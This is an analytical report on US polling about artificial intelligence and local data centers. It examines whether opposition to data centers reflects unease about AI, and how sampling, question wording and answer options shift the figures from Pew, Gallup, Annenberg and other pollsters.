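# Public attitudes to AI and the wider anxiety about technological change: what polls show and how they are explained

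## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) became a political issue in the United States in 2026, and much of the argument was about data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on. Technology companies want to build more of them, and many people who live near the proposed sites object. Pollsters ask Americans both what they think of AI and what they think of a data center near their home, and a lot of commentary treats the answers as one attitude. Some commentators go further and see the unease about AI as an expression of an older unease about technological change in general, or about jobs and power.

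Two surveys show why those readings need checking. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a national sample of adults in February and March 2026, then surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, a difference that chance alone could produce. If people oppose data centers because they dislike AI, it is odd that opposition rose so fast while dislike of AI barely changed.

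Many writers nonetheless hold that opposition to data centers is mainly about dislike of AI. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, calls data centers "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself". This report uses the term "proxy claim" for a statement that an attitude to one thing mainly expresses an attitude to another. The word "mainly" matters because nobody disputes that some opponents of data centers dislike AI.

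The Brookings commentary also ties the land-use fights to worry about jobs and about the power of a few companies, so it makes two claims. The first link is the claim that opposition to data centers expresses unease about AI. The second link is the claim that unease about AI expresses a wider anxiety about technological change, economic insecurity or loss of control. Either can hold without the other. For example, only the first link holds for a resident who has a secure job and no objection to other technologies, but fights the local data center because she thinks advanced AI is dangerous. Only the second holds for a neighbor who fears AI mostly because his working life has felt precarious for twenty years, but opposes the data center because of the noise.

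Good evidence for each link is not enough to show that data-center protests are about economic insecurity, because both links can hold to some degree even if the whole chain does not. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two attitudes go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Suppose opposition to data centers correlates at 0.5 with unease about AI, and unease about AI correlates at 0.5 with economic insecurity. The correlation between opposition and insecurity could then lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If unease about AI is the only thing connecting them, the correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and insecurity would account for about 6% of the variation in opposition.

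### What a data center is

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) defines a data center as a physical facility that houses computer systems for managing and transmitting data. A typical one contains servers (computers that do work for other computers over a network), storage devices and network equipment. In data centers that serve AI, the servers hold specialized chips such as graphics processing units. These chips perform the calculations needed to train and run AI models, according to Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026). Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and running the model means using it afterwards to respond to each request.

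American data centers used an estimated 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The estimate excludes cryptocurrency.

Data centers also deliver streaming video and store people's files, though, and Our World in Data warns in *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) that its figures allow no separate estimate for AI. This complicates the first link, because a person who hears "data center" may think of AI or may think of file storage. The Annenberg interviewers asked about "the construction of new data centers in your area" without mentioning AI, but the question was part of a set about AI, which may well have made people think of it.

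### What commentators mean by "proxy"

Writers who call the data center a proxy, or something like it, mean quite different things.

Some mean that data centers are a symbol. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes them as a "physical symbol of wider AI anxiety". The blogger amerex, in *The data center backlash and the economic politics of AI*, separates symbolic reasons for opposition from material ones, such as noise and the strain on local utilities, and thinks voters have both. Opponents need not be hiding a motive in this sense of the claim, since a person can openly dislike a data center for what it stands for and also dislike the noise.

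Others mean that data centers are a tactical target. People who want to slow AI down have few ways to do it, since releasing a chatbot requires no county permit, but they can try to block data centers, which need local approval. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving or building a kind of project, and Tech Policy Press' *The real race for an AI moratorium* presents stopping data centers as the way to get one on AI. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) describes the same strategy but rejects it as a "tempting shortcut" that would not deliver democratic oversight of the technology. Tactical opponents choose their target deliberately, so they have reason to object even to a data center three states away, and they might drop the objection in return for strong enough rules on AI. They may also leave their motive out when they speak to a zoning board,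 if an argument about water would be more persuasive.

The third meaning is displaced emotion, in which people who are anxious about something large direct that anxiety at data centers, perhaps without noticing. The Federalist, a conservative magazine, traces skepticism on the right to deep anxiety rather than to how data centers work. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that rebutting complaints about costs changes few minds because costs were never the real objection.

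Displaced emotion is the hardest version to test, because it makes a stated reason, the reason a respondent gives for a view, useless as evidence. If an opponent of data centers cites water use, the theorist can reply that the opposition isn't really about water. Masley, a blogger who thinks the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves, points out that commentators who look for a secret motive tend to find one that suits their own politics. He also grants that people often don't understand their own beliefs. That is fair, but it doesn't justify a theory that would survive any answer a respondent might give. Masley examines each rival explanation by asking what we would expect to see if it were true, which is a good method whichever side it favors.

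### Samples and margins of error

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which differ in how they find people. A probability panel is a group of people recruited at random from the whole population to take surveys over time. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on polling explains that Pew, a nonpartisan research organization, picks homes at random from a list of nearly all addresses, contacts people by mail, and does not let anyone sign up on their own. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom come through online ads that offer rewards for taking surveys.

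Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each type, almost 30,000 adults in all, who answered the same questionnaire in 2021. It checked their answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of benchmarks, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. Pew blamed much of the gap on "bogus respondents", who answer "yes" to nearly every question and collect the reward for taking part.

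Enns and Marshall (2026) dispute this lesson in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*. They note that only two or three of every hundred people invited to a rigorous probability survey now take part, and they doubt that those few resemble the rest. Weighting, which counts members of underrepresented groups more heavily, does not fix this. If the less educated people who answer a political survey are unusually interested in politics, giving them extra weight makes the error worse. Enns and Marshall also object that the opt-in samples Pew tested used crude methods. Both work for a survey firm that uses both kinds of sample, so they have a stake in the matter, but their point about who answers is sound. A probability panel is still a better starting point, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of methods, says nearly the same, and accepts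 that opt-in polls can do well enough at measuring what adults as a whole think about a topic.

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling would usually move a poll figure, where "usually" means 95 times in 100. The detailed results in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are enough to work one out. The summer survey had 1,320 respondents and a "design effect" of 1.67, a penalty for the extra uncertainty that weighting brings. For a figure near 50%, the margin is

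1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,320) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

Smaller groups have larger margins. The same sum for the 213 respondents under 30 gives almost 9 points.

An estimated change between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey's result alone, because chance affects both. The Annenberg researchers estimated that opposition to data centers rose by 11.8 points, with a range of 6.9 to 16.6. They estimated that negative views of AI fell by 2.4 points, with a range from a 7.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. They can say with some confidence that views of AI did not sour nearly as much as views of local data centers, but they haven't proved that views of AI stayed the same. The pattern also held among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, so it can't be the result of different people answering in the summer.

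Kennedy (2024) notes in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* that the margin of error doesn't account for people whom the sampling method misses, people who decline to answer, or answers that fail to measure what the pollster had in mind. Real errors therefore tend to be well above the published margin, and one group of statisticians has proposed doubling it. A margin of error has no proper basis for opt-in samples, and *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*, from the American pollsters' professional body, AAPOR, tells reporters not to print one. Trends are more reliable in one respect. If a panel leans the same way in two polls, and the pollster keeps the wording and order of questions the same, most of the lean cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other.

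### What each link predicts

Researchers can use different kinds of evidence to examine the two links. A correlation shows which views go together in the same people, but not which view came first or whether something else caused both. A trend shows what changed and when. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different wordings or information, so they can attribute any difference in answers beyond chance to what they varied. Experiments are the best of the three at isolating a cause, but a word that changes answers in a questionnaire may have had little to do with why people filled the hall at a county meeting.

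If the first link holds, naming AI as the purpose of a data center should lower support for it. An experimenter can test this by asking half the sample about "a data center" and the other half about "a data center for AI". But Masley points out that new AI sites are often far larger than older data centers, so people who hear "AI" may object to the size they imagine rather than to the technology. To separate the two, the experimenter would give both groups the same size, water use and power demand, and vary only the purpose.

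Views of AI should also predict opposition better than living near a data center does. If noise and utility bills were driving the opposition, the people living closest should be the most opposed. But a correlation between disliking AI and opposing data centers would not show that the first causes the second. Residents may come to dislike AI because of a nearby data center, or a general distrust of large companies may produce both attitudes. A weak effect of distance would not necessarily support the AI explanation either, because someone a hundred miles from the nearest site can read about dry wells and expect the same if a developer came to town.

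The claim also predicts that rules on AI would soften the opposition. This prediction applies most strongly to the tactical version, since people who block data centers to restrain AI would have less reason to do so once the law restrained it. People with a displaced anxiety might not respond to a new law at all, and people who distrust the government might not trust it to work.

The Annenberg contrast is evidence against the simplest form of the first link, in which growing dislike of AI increases opposition to data centers. Dislike of AI could still contribute without growing, if people who already disliked AI learned that it runs on data centers and came to oppose those too. The rise in opposition could also have nothing to do with AI, and reflect local projects and what people heard about them. Two averages cannot distinguish between these explanations. Interviewing the same people repeatedly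 might help, because under the first explanation, those who turned against data centers by July should mostly be people who already had a negative view of AI in March.

The second link's predictions depend on which wider anxiety a writer means. If the anxiety is about technological change, people who worry about AI should also worry about other new technologies. If it is economic, worry about AI should be greater among people with insecure jobs or finances. If it is about loss of control, worry about AI should be greater among people who distrust the companies and officials in charge. Evidence for one of these predictions is only weak evidence for the others.

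In all of them, it is hard to tell the source of a worry from its content. If a call-center worker fears that AI will take her job, her insecurity is the content of her worry about AI. The second link would hold in her case only if the insecurity came from somewhere else and then affected her view of AI. A better test is to compare people whose troubles have no connection with AI, such as workers at a plant that closed for lack of orders, with similar people who kept their jobs, and see whether the first group became more worried about AI. Researchers also need to allow for respondents who worry about any topic a pollster raises. If people who worry about AI worry just as much about crime and the weather, the correlation between worry about AI and worry about other technologies is little evidence of an anxiety specific to technology.

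## What Americans say about AI's risks and benefits

The best record of how American opinion of AI has changed comes from a question that Pew Research Center has put to its probability panel six times since 2021. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

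| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern took place between December 2022 and August 2023, and the figure has stayed within two points of its August 2023 level since. A change in the question's wording can't explain the jump. Pew's 2021 wording was slightly different and began with a short definition of AI, but the 2021 and 2022 figures are almost the same, and Pew has kept the wording fixed since 2022.

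### What happened in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two weeks before Pew's December survey. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on their most powerful systems. In May, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By August, concern had risen by 14 points since December.

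Greater awareness of AI alone does not seem to explain the rise in concern about it. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points to 33%. But in December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less worried than people who had heard a little, with 31% more concerned than excited, compared with 39%. If the only change had been that seven in every hundred adults moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited would have fallen by about half a point.

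Pew Research Center found that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. So what people heard probably mattered more than how much they heard. Or "AI" may have come to mean something different to them, such as a chatbot that writes essays. The surveys can't separate these explanations. Few people were judging from experience, though, since only 18% of adults in 2023 told Pew that they had ever used ChatGPT.

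### A second series that disagrees

Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup run a yearly survey that also draws on a probability panel. The share of adults who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and was still 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it was back up to 39% in May 2026. Pew's figure barely changed in any of those years.

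Chance can't explain the disagreement. The margins of error in Bentley-Gallup (2025) are 1.8 points for the 2023 survey and 2.1 for 2024, so the margin for the change between them is about 2.8 points, far less than the nine-point fall.

Part of the explanation must be that the questions differ. Gallup asks for a judgment about what AI does, and Pew asks how its growing use makes people feel. Someone who thinks the harms and benefits are about equal can still feel more worried than excited. Also, 56% of respondents in 2024 and 57% in 2025 chose Gallup's middle answer, that AI does "equal amounts of harm and good", while only 38% chose Pew's middle answer in each of those years.

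Gallup also began its series only in May 2023, after the ChatGPT boom and the open letter, so its first figure of 40% may have been unusually high and the later fall a return to normal. But Pew's August 2023 figure came from the same period of heightened concern and did not fall afterwards, so timing explains at most part of Gallup's fall.

The two series look much more alike when respondents are divided by age. The Pew figures in the table come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

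| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pew: more concerned than excited** | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| **Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good** | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Ages 18–29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of adults under 30 giving negative answers rose by eight points in Pew's survey and nine in Gallup's. The following year it rose by another eight points in Pew's and eleven in Gallup's. Gallup attributes the earlier improvement in attitudes mainly to people over 30, and Pew's respondents over 50 also became less concerned between 2023 and 2025. Both pollsters therefore found that concern fell among older Americans but not younger ones, though they differ on how much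 it fell. In Pew's data, the fall happened to offset the rise among younger adults.

Gallup and Pew also differ on the past year. Gallup found negative views rising in every age group, while Pew's figure for people aged 50 to 64 fell by five points. The margin of error for a group about a quarter the size of the whole sample is roughly twice that of the whole sample, so the five-point fall could just about be noise, but the 12-point fall since 2023 is too large for that.

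Quinnipiac University's results for the past year are consistent with Gallup's. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" reached 55% in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. By September it was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opinion probably soured somewhat between spring 2025 and spring 2026, even though answers to Pew's question barely changed.

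Like the Annenberg surveys, Quinnipiac's figures show little change in views of AI after March 2026. So if worsening opinion of AI caused that year's jump in opposition to local data centers, it did so after a delay.

### Age and party

In 2021, adults under 30 were the least concerned group in Pew's survey, and 25% of them were more excited than concerned, compared with only 11% now. They are still slightly less concerned than people over 65, but on several other questions they are the most negative group. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over.

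The share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in Pew's December 2022 survey to 55% in its latest one, three and a half years later. Many young adults must have changed their minds, because turnover in the age group can't explain the whole rise. Roughly 30% of the group changed over that period as people turned 30 and younger people replaced them. Even if every newcomer were more concerned than excited, and the share among the other 70% had stayed at 29%, the total would be only about 50%. Worry about finding work is one likely reason young adults changed their minds.

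Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in their concern about AI. From 2021, Pew found more concern among Republicans, a group in which it includes independents who lean Republican. Republican concern then fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In June 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026).

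Donald Trump's return to office may have helped to reassure Republicans. He supports building data centers and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But his return can't explain most of the Democrats' 25-point shift, because 15 of those points had come by 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

Democrats and Republicans differ by seven points when Pew asks about feelings toward AI in daily life, but by more than 20 when pollsters ask about the pace of its development or how serious its risks are. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a YouGov poll that month, which used an opt-in panel, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious"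 (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Questions about pace and risk are closer to questions about policy, where people may take more guidance from their party.

### The risks and benefits people expect

The most detailed recent list of hopes and fears comes from the October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. The pollsters interviewed 2,545 adults from a probability panel, and the margin of error is two points (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). Of those polled, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good. Strong feelings were mostly negative, with 17% answering "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

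Respondents then rated several possible consequences of AI's growth. The table shows the share who saw a "high risk" of each harm and a "big chance" of each benefit, as reported by ABC News.

| Harm | High risk | Benefit | Big chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Making everyday tasks easier | 34% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | U.S. dominance in AI | 30% |
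| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% | Making people more productive | 20% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Creating many new jobs | 13% |
| Human extinction | 33% | | |

About as many Americans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction as see a big chance that it will make everyday tasks easier. This is remarkable, even though the question is somewhat ambiguous. A "high risk" can mean a likely event or a terrible one, so a person who thinks extinction unlikely might still call it a high risk because so much is at stake. The result therefore doesn't establish that a third of Americans expect to die from AI.

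The choice of items may also make the benefits look weaker. None of the four benefits is medical progress, but medical research is the only one of 13 areas in which the Annenberg Public Policy Center found more people expecting AI to do good than harm, by 57% to 16%. If the ABC pollsters had asked about curing diseases, the top figure in the right-hand column might have been much higher.

Americans' views of AI in medicine also depend on whether a human is in charge. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that in June 2026, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims, and they largely wanted a human to review its work. They were split on whether AI would improve patients' health.

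Democrats and Republicans differ much more on some of AI's risks than on others. Two-thirds of Democrats see a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. Majorities of both parties see a high risk of hacking and of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. ABC News also found that similar majorities at every income level worry about inequality, which suggests that the worry does not come mainly from people short of money.

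Many people also want the technology to slow down. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted that February, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 19% were happy with the pace and the rest were unsure. Seven months later, AP-NORC found that 64% thought it was advancing too quickly. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% said they should slow down. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

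### Good for me, bad for society

Although 57% of respondents in the October poll thought AI is bad for society, they split almost evenly on whether it is good for them personally, with 50% saying good and 49% bad. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked about the next 20 years:

| Expected effect of AI | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
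| On society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| On them personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

An earlier poll for EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, shows the same tendency. In EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, about two in five people expect AI to hurt society more than it helps, but people are more divided about its effect on themselves.

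These figures don't establish that many Americans think AI is good for them but bad for society. In the October poll, 57% said it was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them, so the share who said both could be anywhere from 7% to 50%. If nearly everyone who thinks AI is good for society also thinks it is good for them personally, that share is below 10%.

People can hold both views without contradiction. A translator may be glad that AI halves the time her work takes and also think that most translators will lose their jobs. A student may find a chatbot useful and also believe that a generation of students who use chatbots will learn to write badly.

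Another explanation is that people judge their own lives from experience and society from what they hear. If this fully explained the gap, the gap should be widest among people with the most experience of AI. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but the gap is about the same size in both groups. Among people under 30, 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society and 37% expect it to have one on themselves, a difference of 11 points. The difference is nine points both for people aged 30 to 49 and for those 50 and over. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because age is a rough stand-in for experience.

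The gap may also have little to do with AI. People tend to think misfortunes such as divorce and heart attacks are less likely to happen to them than to others, and the same optimism could affect their answers about technology. To check this, a pollster would have to ask the paired questions about several technologies and see whether the gap for AI is unusually large.

People also see AI as a threat to themselves. Of the 13 areas in the Annenberg survey, respondents rated personal privacy and data security worst, followed by children's safety online and jobs. When Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, a clear majority expected AI to do more harm than good.

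The gap between how people rate AI's effect on society and its effect on themselves is a small piece of evidence against the second link, at least where the wider anxiety is supposed to be about a person's own finances. If people disliked AI mainly because they felt insecure themselves, we would not expect them to rate its effect on society as worse. The gap fits better with worry about where the country is going, though there could still be a minority who feel both insecure and personally threatened.

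### How use and concern can rise together

The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and about a quarter now use them every day. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but use clearly rose. Meanwhile, concern stayed high in Pew's survey and rose in Gallup's. The Quinnipiac University Poll put both trends in the headline of its March 2026 release.

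At any given time, the people who know AI best tend to be less worried about it. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports this pattern, though even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, 31% saw more harm than good and 22% more good than harm. The Annenberg researchers also found regular users less negative. These findings don't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who liked the idea of AI were probably quicker to try it.

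Even if using AI did make people less concerned about it, national concern would fall only slightly. Suppose that 45% of users and 60% of non-users were more concerned than excited, and that new users took on the views of existing ones. A rise in use from 33% to 49% would then lower national concern by only about two and a half percentage points. A slight rise in concern among both users and non-users would cancel that.

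People can use AI without approving of it. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them may have had little choice. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear without anyone asking for them.

Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of all adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users say chatbots help. Yet in the October poll, 38% of adults saw little or no chance of AI making people more productive, nearly twice the share who saw a big chance.

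A helpful tool can also alarm people, because the better it works, the more of their jobs it might do. Most Americans still think AI performs worse than people at the tasks Gallup asks about, but the share who think so has fallen since 2023, by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. In each case, more people now think AI does the task about as well as a person. Gallup also found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year.

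Young adults fit this account fairly well. Most use chatbots, and most expect AI to eliminate jobs. According to Pew Research Center, they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

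## How question wording and sampling change the figures

In 2026, Pew's and Gallup's figures for negative views of AI were 13 points apart. Opposition to a data center near home varied by almost three times as much across polls. Gallup found 71% of adults opposed and 27% in favor (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey found 61% opposed and 14% in favor. A survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, and the polling company Public First found 46% opposed and 26% in favor (*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, 2026). Milltown Partners, a communications firm, found 34% opposed and 38% in favor, according to Axios.

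A writer could therefore honestly cite polling to show either that Americans overwhelmingly reject local data centers or that slightly more would accept one than fight it.

| | Gallup | Annenberg | ITIF | Milltown Partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppose | 71% | 61% | 46% | 34% |
| Favor | 27% | 14% | 26% | 38% |
| Took neither side | 2% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Opponents as a share of those who took a side | 72% | 81% | 64% | 47% |
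| Subject of the question | "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | "new data centers in your area" | A new data center in their community, in a list of ten kinds of project | A data center near their home |
| Answers offered | Strongly or somewhat favor or oppose | Strongly or somewhat support or oppose, or neither | Support, oppose or something else | Support, oppose or something else |
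| Sample | 1,000 adults chosen at random | 1,320 adult citizens from a probability panel | 2,007 adults online | 6,872 registered voters from online panels |
| Dates in 2026 | March 2–18 | June 16–July 19 | August 8–12 | May 10–20 |
| Sponsor | Gallup | University of Pennsylvania | ITIF and Public First | Milltown Partners |

Chance can't explain much of the 37-point gap between the highest and lowest figures for opposition, since Milltown gives a margin of error of 3 points and Annenberg one of 3.5. Timing doesn't explain it either. Opposition rose over these months, yet Gallup polled first and has the highest figure, while ITIF polled last and has the second lowest. In the same week as ITIF's survey, a poll of registered voters for Heatmap, a climate news company, found 75% opposed to a data center near where they live, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose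 a data center near their home* (2026). That is 29 points above ITIF's figure.

The mix of people in each sample doesn't explain much of the difference between the figures either. Gallup, which interviewed 1,000 randomly selected adults according to Bonifield (2026), found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income. Even in the West, where opposition was lowest, 63% were opposed. A pollster who interviewed too many old or rich people should still have got a figure near Gallup's.

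Milltown and YouGov both use opt-in panels, but their results differ. In The Economist/YouGov (2026), which began nine days after Milltown finished, 60% opposed a new data center in their community and 24% supported one. Opt-in sampling therefore does not by itself explain Milltown's figure.

### Room for people in the middle

Gallup offered four answers, two for and two against, and about 2% of people chose none of them. Annenberg added a "neither" answer, and a quarter of respondents chose it.

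Annenberg's earlier survey, which overlapped with Gallup's in March, is a better comparison. It found 49% opposed, 21% in favor and 30% neither. Gallup's figure for opposition was 22 points higher at about the same time. But among respondents who took a side, 72% in Gallup's survey and 70% in Annenberg's were opposed, a difference of only two points.

The neutral answer is probably not the only reason Gallup found more opposition than Annenberg, and the mention of AI is an obvious candidate for another. We would expect people with mild opinions to be the ones who choose a neutral answer, yet the two surveys differ most in their share of strong opponents, which was 48% for Gallup and 31% for Annenberg. Their shares of mild opponents were 23% and 18%. It is hard to believe that a sixth of Americans would move from "strongly oppose" to "neither" just because "neither" was available.

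The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked nearly the same question as Gallup, including the word "AI", but added a "no opinion" option. About 65% of its 3,200 respondents were opposed and fewer than 20% were in favor. It published the results in June, after opinion had moved, so the comparison with Gallup doesn't isolate the effect of the added option. The results are close to what Annenberg found that summer with a question that didn't mention AI.

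Offering a middle answer matters just as much in questions about AI itself. Nearly everyone in the October 2026 ABC News poll picked a side, and 57% called AI bad for society. Annenberg let people answer that AI's impact on the country would be equally positive and negative. In its summer survey, 35% chose that answer, 39% said negative and 18% said positive. The ABC News poll could be reported as showing that most Americans think AI is bad, and the Annenberg survey as showing that fewer than four in ten do, without the two results contradicting each other.

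A balanced answer is also hard to interpret. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and destroy the job market can choose "equally positive and negative", and so can someone who has never thought about it. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" option has the same problem. When the middle group shrinks, as it did in Pew's data in 2023, we can't tell whether torn people made up their minds or indifferent people started to care.

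### Whether the question brings AI to mind

Gallup told people that the data center was for AI. Annenberg didn't, but asked about data centers in a set of questions on AI. YouGov's respondents had just answered seven questions about AI, the last of which included the statement that if anybody builds a superintelligence, "everyone on earth will die". ITIF instead listed the data center with new housing, a warehouse and a train station.

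Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), from early May, went further in leaving out AI. It described data centers as powering high-speed internet for things such as "remote work, education, and telehealth", and 49% favored one in their community while 40% were opposed. In June, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) instead introduced the subject with "massive data centers needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems". Neither description is false, but they give very different ideas of what a data center is.

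The comparison suggests that opposition is higher when people have AI in mind, but it can't establish this. Both polls surveyed registered voters online, but the Napolitan question also listed several benefits of data centers and no drawbacks, and it was asked before most of the summer's rise in opposition. ITIF's poll is better evidence because it varied the data centers' purpose within one survey, and found less support for those that train AI than for those that handle online banking.

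### Near home or somewhere in the country

Pollsters can be much surer about the effect of location, because some have asked the same people about data centers both in the country and in their own community. In April 2026, the polling firm Global Strategy Group surveyed registered voters for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. Its report *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) shows that 43% supported building data centers in the U.S. and 34% opposed it, while 35% supported building them in their own community and 44% opposed it. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes a similar drop in support when the question moves from the nation to the community, and then to property near people's homes.

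YouGov's figures look like a third example. In its survey, 48% said new data centers were bad for the country, and 60% opposed one in their own community. But the question about the country offered a "neither good nor bad" answer, which 17% chose, and the question about the community did not. Among those who took a side, the negative share was nearly the same, at 69% for the country and 71% for the community. The share who supported a local data center was also two points higher than the share who said data centers were good for the country. A reader who saw only the 48% and the 60% might attribute the gap to selfishness, when it could be an effect of the answer options.

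Polls also differ in how they describe "near". "In your area" could mean the next street or the next county. In July, a Public First poll for POLITICO asked about a data center within three miles of people's homes, and 41% were opposed and 24% in favor, according to BTW Media. ITIF found slightly more opposition a month later when it asked about the vaguer "community", so vagueness about distance probably doesn't explain why ITIF's figure is low.

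The POLITICO poll also makes Milltown's result less strange. Public First found 28% opposed in January. If opposition rose steadily from then until July, it would have been about 37% in mid-May, when Milltown found 34%. Milltown found much more support than that trend implies (38%, against about 28%), but the two firms roughly agree on opposition. They disagree with Gallup, Annenberg and YouGov, and the published figures don't show whether this is because of how they recruit people, what they ask first or which answers they allow.

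### Opinions made up on the spot

Some respondents have no opinion about data centers until a pollster asks for one, and survey researchers call the answers they then give non-attitudes. In January 2026, a quarter of American adults had heard nothing at all about data centers, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). Almost everyone gave an answer about data centers in a Gallup survey that began five weeks later.

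Pew gave people more of a chance to say they didn't know. It asked whether data centers were good or bad for five things, and on each, 17% to 27% of all adults said they weren't sure. Including the quarter who had heard nothing about data centers, the share without a view ranged from 42% on local jobs to 52% on local tax revenue.

Opposition to data centers had grown by summer. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,023 adults in early June, in which most people still felt they did not know a lot about data centers. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, and many people weren't sure, according to CBS text that the Illinois political writer Miller (2026) quotes in *CBS poll*.

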